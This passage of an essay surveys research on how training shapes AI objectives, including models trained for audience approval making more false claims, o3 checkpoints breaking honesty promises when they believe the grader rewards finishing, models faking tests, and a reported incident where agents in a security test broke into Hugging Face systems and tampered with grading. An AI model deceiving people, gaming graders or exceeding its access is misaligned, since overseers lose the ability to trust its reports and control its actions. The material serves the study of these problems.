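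Millidge expects this only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them, and they must be able to gain by working together. They also have to communicate, remember one another and meet again. Cheating must be possible, because many values exist to prevent it. Finally, the agents' computing power must be limited, because a value like "do not steal" is a rule of thumb for agents that cannot calculate in each case whether stealing would benefit them.

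AI systems might not meet these conditions. One could become much stronger than all the others together. Systems that each want a single thing, such as paper clips or staplers, would have less to trade than people, who want many things. If AI systems could read one another's internal states, deception might become impossible, and if they could merge, they might have no need to bargain. Very capable systems might always be able to work out when betraying a partner would benefit them. They might find that it never would, in which case they would cooperate without having values in the usual sense.

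By these standards, AlphaZero's training could not have produced kindness. Its copies were equally strong, but they had nothing to gain by cooperating, no way to talk and no memory of earlier games. Because equal power is one of the conditions, well-matched AI systems might learn to treat one another decently without treating much weaker humans the same way.

Millidge's argument is compatible with the sceptic's. Evolution changed the drives people are born with, which act as their reward, whereas self-play changes the policy and leaves the reward as the programmer wrote it. Competition could shape the objectives of AI systems in a similar way to evolution if people kept copying the systems that got on well with others and dropped the rest.

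Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model this kind of selection. Copies of one agent all face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations the environment rewards the task, in 20% it rewards the rule, and only the copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce. If a share q of the copies chooses the task and each survivor leaves m copies, the long-run growth rate is

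log m + 0.8·log q + 0.2·log(1 − q).

Growth is highest at q = 0.8, where the population multiplies by about 0.61m per generation on average, compared with 0.50m if the copies split evenly. If every copy chooses the task, each has the best possible odds of picking the rewarded action, but they all die out the first time the environment rewards the rule. Copies that always act alike therefore do worse here than a mixed population, even though an individual in the mixed population picks the rewarded action only 68% of the time.

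Brennan and colleagues then let the agent learn how often to follow the rule by counting past rewards. They call this *socialization* when people supply the rewards. Suppose an agent has seen the rule rewarded 90 times and the task 10 times, so it follows the rule 90% of the time. If it then trains where only the task is rewarded, its rate of following the rule falls to 50% after 80 more rewards. With ten times as much earlier experience, the same drop would take 800. But the first agent breaks the rule a quarter of the time after only 20 rewards, and an agent that forgets old experience would change faster.

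This model treats the agent's disposition as only a set of frequencies, so it leaves open whether the agent cares about the rule. Brennan and colleagues tested the idea on small neural networks and do not claim that language models work the same way. They stress that a badly designed environment can socialize an agent as effectively as a well-designed one.

### Training for an audience's approval

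In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win the approval of simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates, or social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, one model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom explained what they thought of the messages and chose one. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the message that most of them chose, along with the reasoning that had led to it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

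This resembles self-play in that two copies compete, but other parties decide which one wins. The table shows results for the version with comments. The last two columns give the share of messages in which GPT-4o found at least one false claim when it compared the message with the facts the writer had received.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False claims before | False claims after |
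|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were prompted to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased. The study's best-known figure, a 189% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. The abstract also pairs figures from different models, listing Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

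The gains carried over to people in the one case El and Zou checked. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

The false claims probably arose because the audience saw only the messages. A customer who cannot check a pitch against the product description has no reason to rate it lower for exaggerating. In Liao and colleagues' negotiation game, by contrast, a misleading message could ruin a deal for both players, and self-play made false messages rarer. So whether feedback from others encourages honesty depends on what they can find out and on the consequences of lying.

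Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so training for approval does not always make posts less truthful. El and Zou mainly compare the trained models with untrained ones, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change comes from the audience's preferences and how much from fine-tuning a model on its own writing. The results also do not establish the models' objectives. A model that exaggerates may be trying to sell, or may only have learned the style of winning pitches.

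### Siding with the grader

In much of language model training, an automated grader scores the model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) called the second objective *reward-seeking* and tried to measure it directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Both kinds of model give the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

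The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed:

1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents which implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did. The more a model's behaviour follows the supposed wishes of the grader, the more reward-seeking it is.

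Models often recognise a test that states the grader's wishes in the prompt, though that design would have been simpler. GPT-5.5 recognised one and wrote its code the way the user wanted, apparently because it thought the test was checking for this.

In one task, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise at two stages of its training.

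| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it thought the grader valued honesty, and much less honest when it did not. A test in which the grader rewarded honesty would have made the late checkpoint look better.

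Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users or developers, though the trend varied between tasks. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the effect changed little during training, so the model had not simply become more suggestible. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's wishes by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 86 after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

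The o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so these figures do not describe the product that people used. As a side effect, both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The method also cannot show whether a model pursues the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

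The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, nevertheless thinks that reward-seeking is now common. A co-author of the o3 study, he distinguishes it from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. Either can occur without the other:

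| | Does not think about reward | Thinks about reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts as intended** | Solves a programming task | Decides not to fake the tests because a grader might notice |
| **Acts in an unintended way** | A simulated boat spins in circles for points | Fakes the tests because that will probably score higher |

The driving policy that went round the end of a red light belongs in the same category as the boat, because it had no concept of a reward. Anyone who watches closely can see such exploits. The model in the top right-hand cell is harder to recognise, because it behaves well as long as it expects a competent grader to check its work.

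Meinke gives an example from the summer of 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that break-in, so he concludes that the agents worked it out because they wanted a high score. Brennan and colleagues recount that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. An independent investigation found that much of their activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system, but also that some agents refused to take part and some helped others without benefit to themselves. The incident fits reward-seeking, but it does not establish what led the agents to behave this way.

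### More varied training

Varied training can remove some wrong objectives. If designers move the coin around, an agent that always runs right earns less, and training corrects it. Varied partners had a similar effect in Overcooked, where they exposed conventions that only a copy of the agent would share. But even highly varied training may not leave an agent with only the objective its designers intended.

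Varied training cannot remove reward-seeking in this way. When the coin is moved, running right no longer reliably earns the reward, but doing what the grader rewards earns it in every setting. Højmark and colleagues make this point about training on a wider range of tasks, arguing that a competent reward-seeker may score as well on all of them as a model that does what its developers intend.

More variety might even make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model in which a language model can handle each task in one of two ways. It can use a skill that suits the task, or it can reason about what the grader wants. In simplified form, the probability p of reasoning about the grader changes at a rate proportional to

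p(1 − p)(S − L),

where S is the average reward when the model reasons about the grader and L is the average reward when it does not. Whichever approach earns more becomes more common. Both approaches also improve with practice, and what the model learns in one environment partly carries over to others.

If an agent has 1,000 practice attempts in a single environment, a skill that works only there gets up to 1,000 attempts. If the same attempts are spread over 100 environments, each local skill gets about ten. A strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 1,000, provided that what the agent learns carries over fully between environments. In the simulations, reward-seeking took over when the environments were varied enough, even if it was rare at the start, as long as it gave some advantage on average and carried over at least as well as local skills.

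The conclusion depends heavily on these assumptions, and the post calls several of them unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task does not help a model that reasons about the grader. Readers added that local habits may sometimes be easier to learn, and that a general strategy need not be reward-seeking. Arithmetic, for example, is also useful in many environments. Variety might therefore strengthen skills that designers want as well as unwanted reward-seeking.

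Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it on several models and training set-ups. Such measurements could help test whether variety favours reward-seeking in real training as it does in the simple model.

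The hypothesis in *Physics of RL* is about varied environments, but it may extend to varied partners, because a learner can treat its partners as part of its environment. If it does, training with many partners would favour a general strategy, such as finding out what each partner responds to. Weis and colleagues' agents learned something like this, which led them to cooperate because some of their partners rewarded cooperation. With El and Zou's audiences, the same strategy would favour whatever the audience could not check.

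The documents that Højmark and colleagues used could help test whether training with varied partners changes a model's objectives. Researchers could train one group of language models with copies and another with varied partners, on the same tasks and with the same reward. They could then use the documents to make models in both groups believe that their partners want one thing and the grader rewards the opposite, and compare how often each group sides with its partners.
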